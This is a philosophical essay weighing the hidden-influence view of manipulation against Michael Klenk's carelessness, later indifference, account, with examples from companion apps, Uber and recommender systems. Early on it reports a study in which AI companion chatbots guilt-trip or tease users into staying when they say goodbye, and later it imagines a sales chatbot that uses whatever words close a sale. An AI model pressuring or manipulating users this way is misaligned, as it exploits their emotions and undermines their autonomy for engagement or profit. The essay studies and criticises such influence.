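# Must AI manipulation be hidden? Michael Klenk's carelessness account and the hidden-influence view

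## The view that manipulation is hidden influence, 2018 to 2019

Manipulation is a way of getting people to think, feel or act as someone else wants, and calling something manipulation is usually a criticism. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes it from argument and from threats. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that manipulation is always hidden, meaning that its targets do not realise what is influencing them. Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replied that people often manipulate each other openly. The disagreement matters for AI because a chatbot can steer its users with words that anyone can read on the screen.

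An everyday example is saying goodbye on a companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial friend or partner. A user types that it is time to go, and the program answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to play the user, sent farewells to six apps and collected 200 replies from each. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies pressed the user to stay, for instance through guilt or hints about something the user would miss. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app, did this.

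The researchers then tested the same lines on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a program they knew to be an AI companion, then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a plain "take care," 0.93 after the plea quoted above, and 3.60 after a teasing promise of "one more thing." Based on the participants' own ratings, guilt explained none of the extra messages. Anger helped explain them after each of the tested lines, and curiosity explained them after the teaser.

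Not much about the plea is hidden. The user knows that it comes from a program, can see the appeal to guilt, and can guess that the aim is to keep the conversation going. One participant wrote back, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". De Freitas and colleagues still call these messages emotional manipulation. If manipulation has to be hidden, then either something else about the messages is hidden, such as the money a company makes from longer sessions, or they are not manipulation.

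### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Influence is the neutral, general term, and the other three words name kinds of it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish them in a longer law-review article, *Online Manipulation*, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts will bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion in the narrow sense, since she gives the staff reasons they can weigh, and they may still say no. If she threatens their jobs or puts a gun to their heads, that is coercion, because she leaves them only one acceptable option.

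Susser and colleagues point out that persuasion and coercion both leave a person's ability to decide intact. Staff who face a threat must think clearly enough to see that they have no acceptable alternative, and they can later give that as the reason for their decision. A few people have even defied a gun. Manipulation, on this account, interferes with the deciding itself. Suppose the manager claims a power to fire people that she does not have, or waves a convincing fake gun. Her staff know who is influencing them and what she wants, but they have false beliefs about their options. Only the method is hidden, which is enough for manipulation.

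What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls them the identification question and the evaluation question. The hidden-influence definition answers the first. On the second, Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, but that a greater benefit can outweigh it, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save that person's life. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, and may be justified in doing so. Because the two questions are separate, an influence that is not manipulation can still be wrong for some other reason.

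### What has to be hidden, and from whom

In their June 2019 paper, Susser and colleagues define influence as covert when its targets are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. The law-review article's definition is slightly looser, requiring only that the influence either escape the target's awareness or thwart the target's capacity to become aware of it. An influence that someone overlooks, but would have noticed with a moment's thought, is covert under the looser definition but not under the stricter one. Klenk and others quote the stricter version.

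The two papers also treat vulnerabilities differently. The June paper makes exploiting "decision-making vulnerabilities" part of the definition. These include mental shortcuts that everyone uses and an individual's particular fears or money troubles. In the law-review article, Susser and colleagues specify that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition. Exploiting vulnerabilities is the usual way to hide an influence, and targeting makes it more effective. They add that someone must intend the hiddenness, because accidents and natural causes often shape decisions unnoticed, and people don't feel like puppets when they learn of them.

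Manipulation is also, in their phrase, a "success concept". A person can lie without being believed, but deceives someone only if that person ends up with a false belief, and manipulation resembles deception in this respect. If the target sees through the scheme, there was only an attempt at manipulation. Because it is so hard to establish what a target was thinking, they mostly discuss manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

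The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a difficulty about how much a target must know for an influence not to count as hidden. A government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work, yet it seems absurd to call the warnings covert. Susser and colleagues answer that reliable assumptions are enough, and smokers can tell roughly why the picture is there and how it is meant to affect them. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would be hidden even though the picture was just as visible, because smokers' reasonable assumptions about its source and aim would be wrong.

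This reply makes the view more demanding than the phrase "hidden influence" suggests. Susser and colleagues write that, to neutralise manipulation, people would have to understand who is manipulating them, with what strategies, and why, so a bare notice would not be enough.

### Insecure teenagers and tired drivers

Susser and colleagues apply their definition to a case from May 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, advertisers could use the platform to reach teenagers as young as fourteen at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it targeted advertisements this way. Susser and colleagues consider the practice, if anyone carried it out, undoubtedly manipulative. Teenagers can see the advertisement and that the advertiser wants to sell something, but few would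 know why they are seeing that advertisement at that moment, so the method is hidden.

Their verdicts on Uber are mixed. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it cannot order them to work longer. It showed them "heat maps" that mixed current demand with predicted demand, and the authors judge these clearly manipulative because they mislead. Uber also lined up the next ride before the current one had ended. The authors do not class this as obvious manipulation, because drivers may feel rushed but probably understand what is happening.

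A driver who tried to log out saw a message that began "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and urged the driver to keep earning. Another version said the driver was ten dollars short of an arbitrary total. Susser and colleagues accept that such prompts exploit a known weakness, people's preoccupation with reaching goals, but conclude that they are not manipulation because they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. Susser and colleagues would worry if a future version secretly timed the prompts to a driver's unpaid bills.

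The logout prompt is the closest example in the 2019 papers to the companion app's plea. Both appear as the person is leaving, target a weakness, and are openly visible. The verdict on Uber depends on whether the influence is hidden, so deliberately exploiting a driver's known bias for profit does not count as manipulation if the driver can see it.

### The case for the view

An early version of the idea appears in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), where Robert Goodin defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will", and added that in the strongest sense it "happens invisibly". A year later Alan Ware gave four conditions for manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, treats one of them as the distinguishing mark, namely that the target does not know of, or does not understand, how the manipulator affects the choice. Susser and colleagues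 keep the secrecy but drop Goodin's condition that manipulation goes against the target's putative will, since they think a person can be manipulated and still do what he or she would have done anyway.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 article, among the earliest on manipulation, fits the hidden-influence view less well. Rudinow did remark that persuasion and coercion seem open while manipulation seems "more mysterious". But in his main example, which Noggle retells, a psychiatric clinic turns a man away, and he tells the admitting officer that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic has to take him in. He does so, and the clinic admits him. Rudinow counts the officer among the people the man manipulated, although the officer had heard the whole plan beforehand.

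The first argument for the view is that it fits ordinary usage. Klenk grants that it seems to capture very well how people use the word, and he cites the familiar picture of a puppeteer pulling strings in the background. Susser and colleagues argue that someone who has given in to a threat resents the constraint, while someone who discovers they have been manipulated feels played. But people also speak of manipulative nagging and guilt trips, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes are hard not to notice.

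A stronger reason is that the view explains how manipulation damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can stand behind. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to talk them into something can take that into account, and discount the attempt or guard against it, but nobody can do this with an influence they have not noticed. Susser and colleagues argue that targets cannot deliberate competently, because they do not know that someone has arranged their choices to move them, and cannot endorse the resulting decision as authentically theirs.

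This account also covers manipulation that benefits its target. In one of the authors' examples, friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight. Without telling you why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink, which you agree is the better decision. The friends have still manipulated you, because their plan shaped what seemed to be your own thinking. An account that located the harm in bad outcomes would miss this. The argument depends on awareness restoring people's control, and how far it does is partly a question for experiments.

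The hidden-influence view also has practical appeal because it makes it easy to see why digital technology worries people. Susser and colleagues note that constant data collection exposes people's weaknesses, that platforms can adapt to each user, and that people stop noticing a familiar interface, much as they stop noticing a pair of glasses.

### The demarcation dilemma

The argument that Klenk considers most significant for the view concerns the line between manipulation and coercion. People commonly assume that victims of manipulation still act of their own free will, if less fully than usual, and that victims of coercion do so much less or not at all. But a manipulator also has some control over the target, or the image of the puppeteer would make no sense. This raises the question of where manipulation ends and coercion begins.

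Klenk thinks the main theoretical strength of the hidden-influence view is that it offers a way out of what he calls the demarcation dilemma. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong. If the target does not go along willingly, then on Klenk's reasoning the target is not strictly acting at all, and the influence is coercion. Either way, there is nothing left to call manipulation. When the influence is hidden, the target goes along willingly, so there is no coercion, but does so in ignorance, so there is something to object to. Klenk still rejects the view and looks for another way out of the dilemma.

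Susser and colleagues had already used a similar dilemma to argue against supposed cases of open manipulation. In a second martini story, your friends know that you ought not to drink and openly tempt you with the finest martinis. Susser and colleagues argue that if you cannot resist, your friends have coerced you, and if you can resist but don't, bad reasons have persuaded you. They say the same of blatant guilt trips. The claim about coercion is strained, because by their own definition coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, and a tray of martinis does not remove the option of not drinking.

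Klenk's version has a weakness at the same point. He concedes in a footnote that people who give in to coercion still act, in a limited sense. If so, reluctance alone doesn't prove coercion, and a person might go along with an open influence neither willingly nor under compulsion. The companion-app experiment seems to include such people. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving. In about three quarters of them, the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, with a prominent "End Conversation" button on the screen. Nobody had coerced them, and it would be odd to say that they stayed willingly. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that nobody had manipulated them either, and that the chatbot's message was merely a nuisance. Anyone who calls it manipulation has to explain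 what, other than secrecy, makes it so.

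## Klenk's 2021 argument that manipulation can be open

It is only worth looking for another mark of manipulation if open manipulation exists. Klenk argues that it does, first with five examples and then by asking what the hidden-influence view implies about targets who notice the influence. Three of the examples come from other philosophers, and two are his own, set online. In all five, the target knows something about the influence, but a defender of the view can reasonably ask whether its source, aim and method are all open.

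### Five examples

In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, thinks she ought to feel that way, and succeeds in getting her to cancel. Janice knows that Mike is trying to influence her and what he wants. The story leaves open whether she also recognises his method, so Klenk adds in a footnote that both might know exactly what he is doing, and that she would probably still give in, especially if he is sincere. Nothing is then hidden, but Mike's sincerity also makes the example less clearly one of manipulation. If he really will be sick with fear, he has told his daughter something true that bears on her decision, and a defender of the hidden-influence view can call that heavy-handed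 persuasion.

Moti Gorin's example is harder to explain away. A recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He hopes that a relapse will disqualify her, and he makes no secret of it. After a stressful event she takes a drink, then more, misses days of work and loses the promotion. She knew the source, the aim and the method. She may not have known how strongly the sight of a drink would affect her, but he did nothing to conceal this fact about her own craving.

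Klenk's examples involve people who know how online influence works. Zaire is an expert in behavioural targeting, the practice of choosing advertisements for people based on what they do online. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had not planned to have children and tries to ignore what she recognises as marketing, yet she begins to wonder whether she should have them. She knows that the advertisers want her money and roughly how they found her. But as Klenk acknowledges, she may not notice the emotional process by which the advertisements change her mind.

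Susser and colleagues can hardly rely on that objection, because for graphic cigarette warnings they asked only that smokers roughly understand the influence, and Zaire understands far more than that. A better objection is that Zaire's doubts look like a side effect, while Klenk's own definition requires the manipulator to aim at the effect. The advertisers want to sell baby products, and nothing in the story suggests that they want her to have a baby.

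Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side. She also knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her. After browsing, she still feels more resentment towards the media and the Left. These people's influence on her is open because she knows who they are, what they want and how they go about it. She understands the algorithm less well. Klenk calls her belief about it a "folk theory", and even if it is roughly right, she cannot tell which posts the algorithm left out or how a different selection would have made her feel.

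The wartime example, which Klenk takes from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, does not work as he tells it. In it, American soldiers in the Second World War will fight only if it is common knowledge that nobody will defect. Japanese propagandists announce that they will treat black defectors well. The black soldiers know this is false and that the point is to spread distrust. The propagandists realise this, but hope the white soldiers do not know how much their black comrades know. Even white soldiers without prejudice will suspect that some of the others are racists. Trust breaks down, and the army withdraws the black units.

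Klenk concludes that the Americans were manipulated without being deceived. But the trick does not sway the black soldiers, who see through it. It works on the white soldiers because they do not know what the black soldiers know. They may well recognise an appeal to racism, as Klenk says, but an essential part of the method is hidden from them.

### Coercion, bad reasons or manipulation

An open influence need not be manipulation. In their law-review article, Susser and colleagues had already discussed Barnhill's father, Gorin's colleague, and Noggle's example of Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness, and denied that any of them manipulates. They argued, as they did about their martini story, that open temptation is either coercion or persuasion by bad reasons. They even treated weakness of will as support for their position, arguing that if temptation sets off an inner struggle you are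 aware of, there can be no doubt that you made the final choice.

Klenk says in one sentence that such cases can't plausibly be described as coercion, and he does not discuss the claim about bad reasons. No published reply to him by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum has turned up, so the position to consider is the one they took in 2019.

Cohen (2023) supplies the missing argument about coercion in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* He is arguing against another philosopher who thinks that manipulation has to be hidden, and his main example is open seduction. If this were coercion, adulterers could escape blame by showing that someone had openly seduced them, and sex that followed an open seduction would count as rape. It would also mean that two people could coerce each other at the same time. For example, a wife seduces her husband to keep him at home, he starts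 pretending that he needs to go out so that she will do it again, and she sees through this and plays along. In Cohen's mildest case, drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know what the visits are for, and the visits still affect what they prescribe, but nobody has forced them.

These examples show that open manipulation is not always coercion, but Susser and colleagues never claimed that it was. They can say that the doctors acted on bad reasons. An example that Cohen borrows from Barnhill is harder for them to explain. You and your partner have agreed to settle holiday plans between yourselves, and you do not want to go camping. During the discussion, your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You correctly judge that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Nobody has coerced you, and your reason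 is a good one. Susser and colleagues would have to class this as persuasion, like the offer of overtime pay, because your partner has changed your options openly. Yet it would be natural to complain that your partner had manipulated you.

Their dilemma also depends on an assumption about autonomy. Susser and colleagues conclude that nobody has manipulated the openly tempted person because she still makes her own decision. This follows only if manipulation always reduces autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal as the June paper, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If they are right, the rival may have manipulated the recovering alcoholic even if she made her own choice. But they then lose the simplest explanation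 of what is wrong with manipulation, which is that it reduces autonomy.

Klenk accepts that a case against the hidden-influence view should not rest entirely on intuitions about examples, so he also cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Klenk argues that, on the hidden-influence view, Wood would have misunderstood the word "manipulation". This follows only if every hidden influence deceives. Klenk thinks it does, in a broad sense of "deceive", but Wood may not have meant the word so broadly. Cohen describes a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers then wrongly believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen thinks the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them, and few of them will notice the colour's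 effect.

More examples may not settle the matter. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation: Charting the field*, warn that philosophers' intuitions may not be shared outside Western, educated and rich societies. They also leave open whether all manipulation has something in common or whether its instances only resemble clear cases, such as Iago's treatment of Othello. If they only resemble clear cases, almost any interesting definition will meet counterexamples. That would count against both the claim that manipulation is always hidden and the claim in the subtitle of Klenk's 2021 article that it is "always careless".

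### If the target had noticed

Klenk's other argument is meant to work whatever one thinks of the examples. On the hidden-influence view, an influence would not have been manipulation if the target had uncovered it. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in it. If she realises that he is playing on her pride, the view implies that he has not manipulated her. Klenk sees a conceptual, a moral and a practical problem with this implication.

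The conceptual problem is that whether someone manipulates should depend on what they do, but the hidden-influence view makes it depend on how the target responds. It even makes it depend on luck, since the buyer might spot the trick by accident. But Susser and colleagues compare "manipulate" with "deceive", which depends on the target in the same way, and nobody finds that absurd.

The comparison with lying fails when people notice an influence and give in to it anyway. Someone who sees through a lie normally stops believing it, but a buyer can recognise that a salesman is appealing to her pride and still be swayed into buying the expensive car. The hidden-influence view implies that he only attempted to manipulate her, just as if she had refused, even though he got the sale. This is hard to accept because he seems to have manipulated her openly, so the argument needs an example after all.

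Klenk also raises a moral problem for the hidden-influence view. If targets can uncover an influence, they can prevent the manipulation, and Klenk finds it plausible that they are then obliged to prevent it. Some victims of manipulation would therefore be guilty of a moral failing, and he rejects the view for this reason. The step from ability to obligation is weak. Someone who could have prevented a burglary by buying a better lock had no moral duty to buy one. Such a duty usually comes with a role. A doctor owes it to her patients to notice what a sales representative is trying to do, but her failure to notice does not make the representative's conduct any better. The stricter of the two 2019 definitions leaves even less room for blaming victims, because it counts an influence as hidden only if the target could not easily have become aware of it.

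Klenk's practical objection to the hidden-influence view concerns policy. If manipulation stops being manipulation when people notice it, governments can either make manipulators hide less or teach the public to notice more. Klenk expects them to choose education, because it is often politically easier than legislating against the perpetrators. He may be right about governments, but the fact that politicians can draw a convenient conclusion from a definition does not make it false.

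Susser and colleagues did not draw that conclusion either. In the June paper, they recommend first of all that governments curtail digital surveillance, and they want people to be more sceptical when companies justify collecting data by the benefits of personalisation. They also call for greater public awareness, but not in place of these measures. In the law-review article, they criticise American data regulation for placing the whole burden on individuals, and propose to begin by holding to account the few powerful actors who control the tools.

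### Weaker versions of the hidden-influence view

A defender of the hidden-influence view can avoid the argument from noticing by defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence. The salesman then manipulates whether or not the buyer sees through him. Klenk objects that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this version, and that it loses the support the view gets from the actual growth of hidden influence online. The first objection is only partly right. Susser and colleagues write in the June paper that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation", although they add that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. In the law-review article, they also assess practices by whether the influencer was trying to conceal the effort, not by whether the concealment worked.

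The more serious weakness of this version is that it does not account for open manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to tempt or guilt others openly are usually trying to hide it and failing. That may be true of many guilt trips, but the colleague in Gorin's example is not trying to hide anything. Some philosophers also believe that people can manipulate without realising it. Jongepier and Klenk mention Kate Manne as one of them, and on her view a manipulator need not be trying to hide anything.

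Another option is to distinguish acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and to require hiddenness only for the latter. Klenk likes the distinction but thinks that the hidden-influence view is about manipulators, since its supporters often point to the selfish intentions of those who build the technology. Susser and colleagues say that one has to look at both the manipulator's intentions and the target's beliefs and actions. Klenk acknowledges that his own definition covers only the manipulator, so a compromise is possible. Gorin's colleague would be acting manipulatively, but the woman he tempts, who saw everything, would not count as manipulated. Klenk could not easily accept this, because he says that both Zaire and Marianne seem manipulated.

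Radim Bělohrad (2019) and Gregory Whitfield (2020) hold that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. According to Bělohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. A target may know that someone is influencing her and still not think hard about whether to resist, because she is wrong about the purpose. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the examples of a teenager who nags for a new phone and adolescents who press a friend to smoke, whose intentions are plain to everyone. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods make the intention deniable. The encyclopedia questions whether this is enough, since nagging and peer pressure do not seem to depend on deniable intentions.

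In a further reply that Cohen quotes, Bělohrad grants that targets sometimes see through a manipulator, but asks whether the manipulator could be completely explicit about the intention. Cohen does not see why this should be the test. A mother who merely says she could make her daughter feel guilty has not yet done so, but a real guilt trip can work even if the daughter sees exactly what is happening. Cohen adds that some manipulators can be explicit, citing open-label placebos, which doctors describe as placebos and which still help patients. This is a poor example, since a patient who knows what the pill is and agrees to take it has little to complain about. Gorin's colleague is a better one, because he is open about wanting the woman to relapse, and she does.

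## From carelessness to indifference, 2020 to 2026

If manipulation can be open, something other than secrecy has to distinguish it from persuasion. Klenk looks for the difference in how the manipulator chose the method. He introduced this account in a 2020 book chapter and stated it as two conditions in a 2021 article. A manipulator aims to use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk called this careless influence.

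The disregard concerns the method, not the target's interests. Parents usually care whether their children have good reasons to go to bed, and a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level may care about the customers' health. On Klenk's account, they are still manipulating if they pick what works without caring whether the method helps the children or customers see the reasons for going to bed or choosing salad. They need not be aware of thinking this way.

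### The test and the insincere politician

Klenk turns the definition into a test by asking whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons to them. If so, the influence is manipulation. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users "Mindful Moments" notifications. The designers are manipulating users if they would have sent the notifications anyway because they keep people using the app, but not if they would have dropped any notification that gave users no reason to be mindful.

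In both the published article and his manuscript, Klenk attaches the verdict of manipulation to the answer "no" in this example. This is evidently a slip, because he explains the "no" by supposing that the designers wanted to maximise engagement for commercial reasons, and such designers would have answered "yes".

*Interpersonal Manipulation*, a companion paper by Klenk, describes a harder case. A politician finds that voters care about the environment. She does not care about it herself, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Moti Gorin had earlier described a similar politician. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs for good reasons, but Klenk thinks the politician has manipulated them because she chose her arguments only for their effect. Someone who holds the hidden-influence view could agree, since she concealed her motive. The case is a problem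 mainly for Robert Noggle's 1996 account, on which manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states.

Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning speech that shows no regard for the truth. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care either way and may happen to say something true. The politician similarly doesn't care whether her reasons are good. She gives good ones because they win votes, and would have been just as happy with bad ones.

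Klenk's test does not clearly support this verdict, however. The politician's voters respond to good arguments, so if hers had given them no reasons, she would have lost votes and would therefore have chosen a different method. The answer to the test question is then "no", and by this test she is not a manipulator. Klenk's verdict requires supposing that arguments that gave no reasons would have won just as many votes. In that case she would have used them, while a politician who wanted voters to understand the issue would not.

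*Interpersonal Manipulation* also gives a more formal version of the account, in which influence must meet two requirements to avoid being manipulation. The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the chosen method does reveal reasons. Klenk wavers over whether a manipulator has to break both requirements or only one. If it takes both, the politician has not manipulated anyone, because her arguments do reveal reasons. If one is enough, a teacher who tries hard to explain something and fails has manipulated the class.

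Klenk adds the requirement about what the method in fact reveals because of an imaginary case in which you can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so it seems you could never manipulate him, and Klenk thinks this is wrong. But a proof also meets the added requirement, so adding it does not solve the problem.

His later wording works better. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that is meant to work on people by a method that was not chosen to show them reasons. The teacher chose the explanation to reveal reasons, but the politician did not choose her arguments for that purpose. People often have mixed motives. For such cases, Klenk's blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) says that what matters is whether revealing reasons played "a decisive role" in the choice.

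By then Klenk had also changed the account's name. He explains that "carelessness" too often made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. In a 2022 chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he describes one such manipulator, Iago, as clever and highly deliberate, yet "utterly negligent" about Othello's reasons. Klenk used "negligence" for a while before settling on "indifference", which makes it clearer that the manipulator may care about everything except revealing reasons.

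### Manipulation that nobody intends

Having an aim may seem to require a conscious plan. Klenk had already loosened that requirement. *Interpersonal Manipulation* allows that people who sulk or turn on the charm may manipulate without realising it, because they are consumed by a need to get their way. In 2024 he went further and allowed the aim to be a function. The influence must then serve some purpose, which excludes pure accidents, but nobody has to have that purpose in mind.

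A website owner can use software that shows visitors different versions of a page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may contain a dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures users, such as a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. Klenk argues that the owner, who wanted sales and never meant to trick anyone, may still be acting manipulatively through indifference to how the page achieves those sales.

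He says something similar about YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system selects videos that keep people watching, even extremist ones. Its function does not include showing viewers a reason to watch, so Klenk classes its influence as manipulative whatever the designers intended. He does mention evidence of intention at Facebook, whose former president, Sean Parker, said the company had asked itself how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. But Klenk thinks the connection between a remark like this and what happens to a particular user is too tenuous to settle whether that user has been manipulated.

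Klenk mentions several possible sources of a thing's function. One is the plan its makers had for its use, but that would make the account depend on intention again. The website example suggests a better answer, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. The winning page is there because it sold more than the alternatives, much as animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and neither explanation requires anyone to have intended the result.

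In the 2021 article, Klenk also argued that there was an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulating them. He wrote that most AI systems could not even comprehend causes, let alone the more intricate relation between a reason and what it is a reason for. He relied on a 2018 book by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, and the premise is out of date. Language models now explain causes, plan experiments and, when asked, set out the considerations for and against a choice.

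The functional version does not need the premise. A smoke alarm understands nothing, but its function is to alert people to a reason to leave the building. A sales chatbot could understand a customer's reasons perfectly and still manipulate the customer, if its function were to close the sale with whatever words worked.

These definitions concern the influencer, so Klenk needs a separate account of what happens to the target. In the 2022 chapter, he proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect Desdemona, his jealousy would have been tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Iago turned out to be a robot, Othello's situation would be the same. Klenk concludes that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. His proposal relies heavily on the words "in the relevant sense", because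 an injustice also explains why a robbery victim hands over a wallet without being manipulated.

### Is coercion a kind of manipulation?

Klenk gave up the hidden-influence view's solution to the demarcation dilemma, so he needs another way to distinguish open manipulation from both willing action and coercion. If the target goes along willingly, Klenk can answer that the manipulator's attitude may still be objectionable. He says only briefly of unwilling targets that manipulation is a broad category and that coercion may be one form of it, distinguished by the use of force and the loss of agency. In his words, "Nobody has said how the demarcation should be done, only that it is needed."

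He had set out to find an account that showed how manipulation differs from coercion, and this answer doesn't fully do that. It implies that a robber who points a gun at someone may well be manipulating them, which is not how most people would describe a robbery.

It also fits badly with *Interpersonal Manipulation*, where Klenk observes that coercers "care a great deal about reasons". A threat works by giving the victim a good reason to comply, and a robber would not make a threat that gave no such reason. Robbers are therefore not manipulators by this test. But the politician also relies on reasons only because they work. If that is enough to show that the robber is not a manipulator, the same is true of her. Otherwise, all ordinary coercion is manipulation, and Klenk's "may" is too weak.

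He could reply that a threat creates a new reason, while his definition concerns reasons the target already has. But an employer who offers overtime pay also creates a new reason, so this reply would make the offer look like manipulation too.

### Too much manipulation?

The most obvious objection to the account is that it covers too much. Klenk accepts that it makes many economic transactions manipulative, because sellers do not usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. It also covers much of what parents do with young children. He replies that "manipulation" should be a morally neutral word. Whether someone manipulates is a yes-or-no question, but how wrong it is, if it is wrong at all, depends on the situation.

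Klenk's account does not treat all selling as manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he imagines a marketer who puts up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine. She is not manipulating people if she wants them to buy it because they see those benefits, even if she wants the sale for her own sake and does not care about the aims of everyone who walks past. But a marketer who put up the same poster only because it sold best would be manipulating people, as the politician does, even though passers-by would learn the same facts from it.

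One of Klenk's criticisms of a rival view also applies to the indifference view. Some philosophers place manipulation on a continuum between persuasion and coercion. Klenk objects that if everything in between counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview, which does not look like manipulation. Candidates wear a suit to make a good impression, and rarely to reveal reasons for hiring them, so the indifference view seems to count dressing up as manipulation too.

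Klenk has also not kept the word "manipulation" neutral. In the 2022 chapter, manipulative behaviour always involves an injustice, though perhaps a trivial one. In the 2024 article, manipulation is "a morally dubious form of influence" that designers of AI should try to avoid. That advice makes sense only if manipulation is worth avoiding, which wearing a suit to an interview is not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a neutral definition doesn't explain what makes the wrongful cases wrong. Klenk's answer in *Interpersonal Manipulation* is that manipulation is wrong where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. Parents, for instance, owe their children more explanation as they grow up. This is plausible, but it means the definition does little to establish whether a seller or a chatbot has done something wrong, because that depends on what it should have told people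 in that situation.

Klenk himself says the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. He explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this without argument. Here he disagrees with Cass Sunstein, who thinks an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. A passenger who shouts to warn the driver of an accident leaves no time for deliberation, but the shout reveals an excellent reason to brake.

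Klenk is unsure whether one case counts as manipulation. Suppose there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, and Kelly wants Bart to vote for him. Bart trusts only sources that support Trump, so he cannot take this evidence in. Kelly instead wins him over by appealing to his enthusiasm for donkeys, the Democratic Party's symbol. This should be manipulation on Klenk's own definition, because the appeal does not reveal why Biden is the better candidate. His hesitation suggests that it may also matter whether the influence helps someone reach the right conclusion in a way that makes sense to them.

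Motives are also hard to establish, and the wording of a message is little help. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. He suggests comparing the actual message with what an influencer who wanted to reveal reasons would have said. A difference would be a sign of indifference. This comparison might expose a recommender system, but not the insincere politician, because a sincere one could have given the same speech. The hidden-influence view has a difficulty with the target instead of the influencer, since it requires evidence of what the target knew.

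Klenk acknowledges a further risk, that generative AI, which produces text or images, will turn out to be manipulative by definition. He thinks this would be unhelpful because legitimate uses of these systems presumably differ from illegitimate ones. The functional version allows for this difference. A system whose function really is to help people see their reasons would not be manipulating them, even if it had learned to write by predicting text.

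### Two rival accounts from 2025

Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025. A symposium in Munich that July devoted one day to each of them and one to Klenk, according to PhilEvents' *Manipulation*. Like Klenk, Noggle and Cohen allow that manipulation can be open, but they explain it differently.

On Noggle's account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides these mistakes into two kinds. Tricks give people a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion ill-suited to the situation. Pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The recovering alcoholic whose rival openly tempted her to drink presumably made the second kind of mistake, since she knew she should not drink and he got her to do it anyway.

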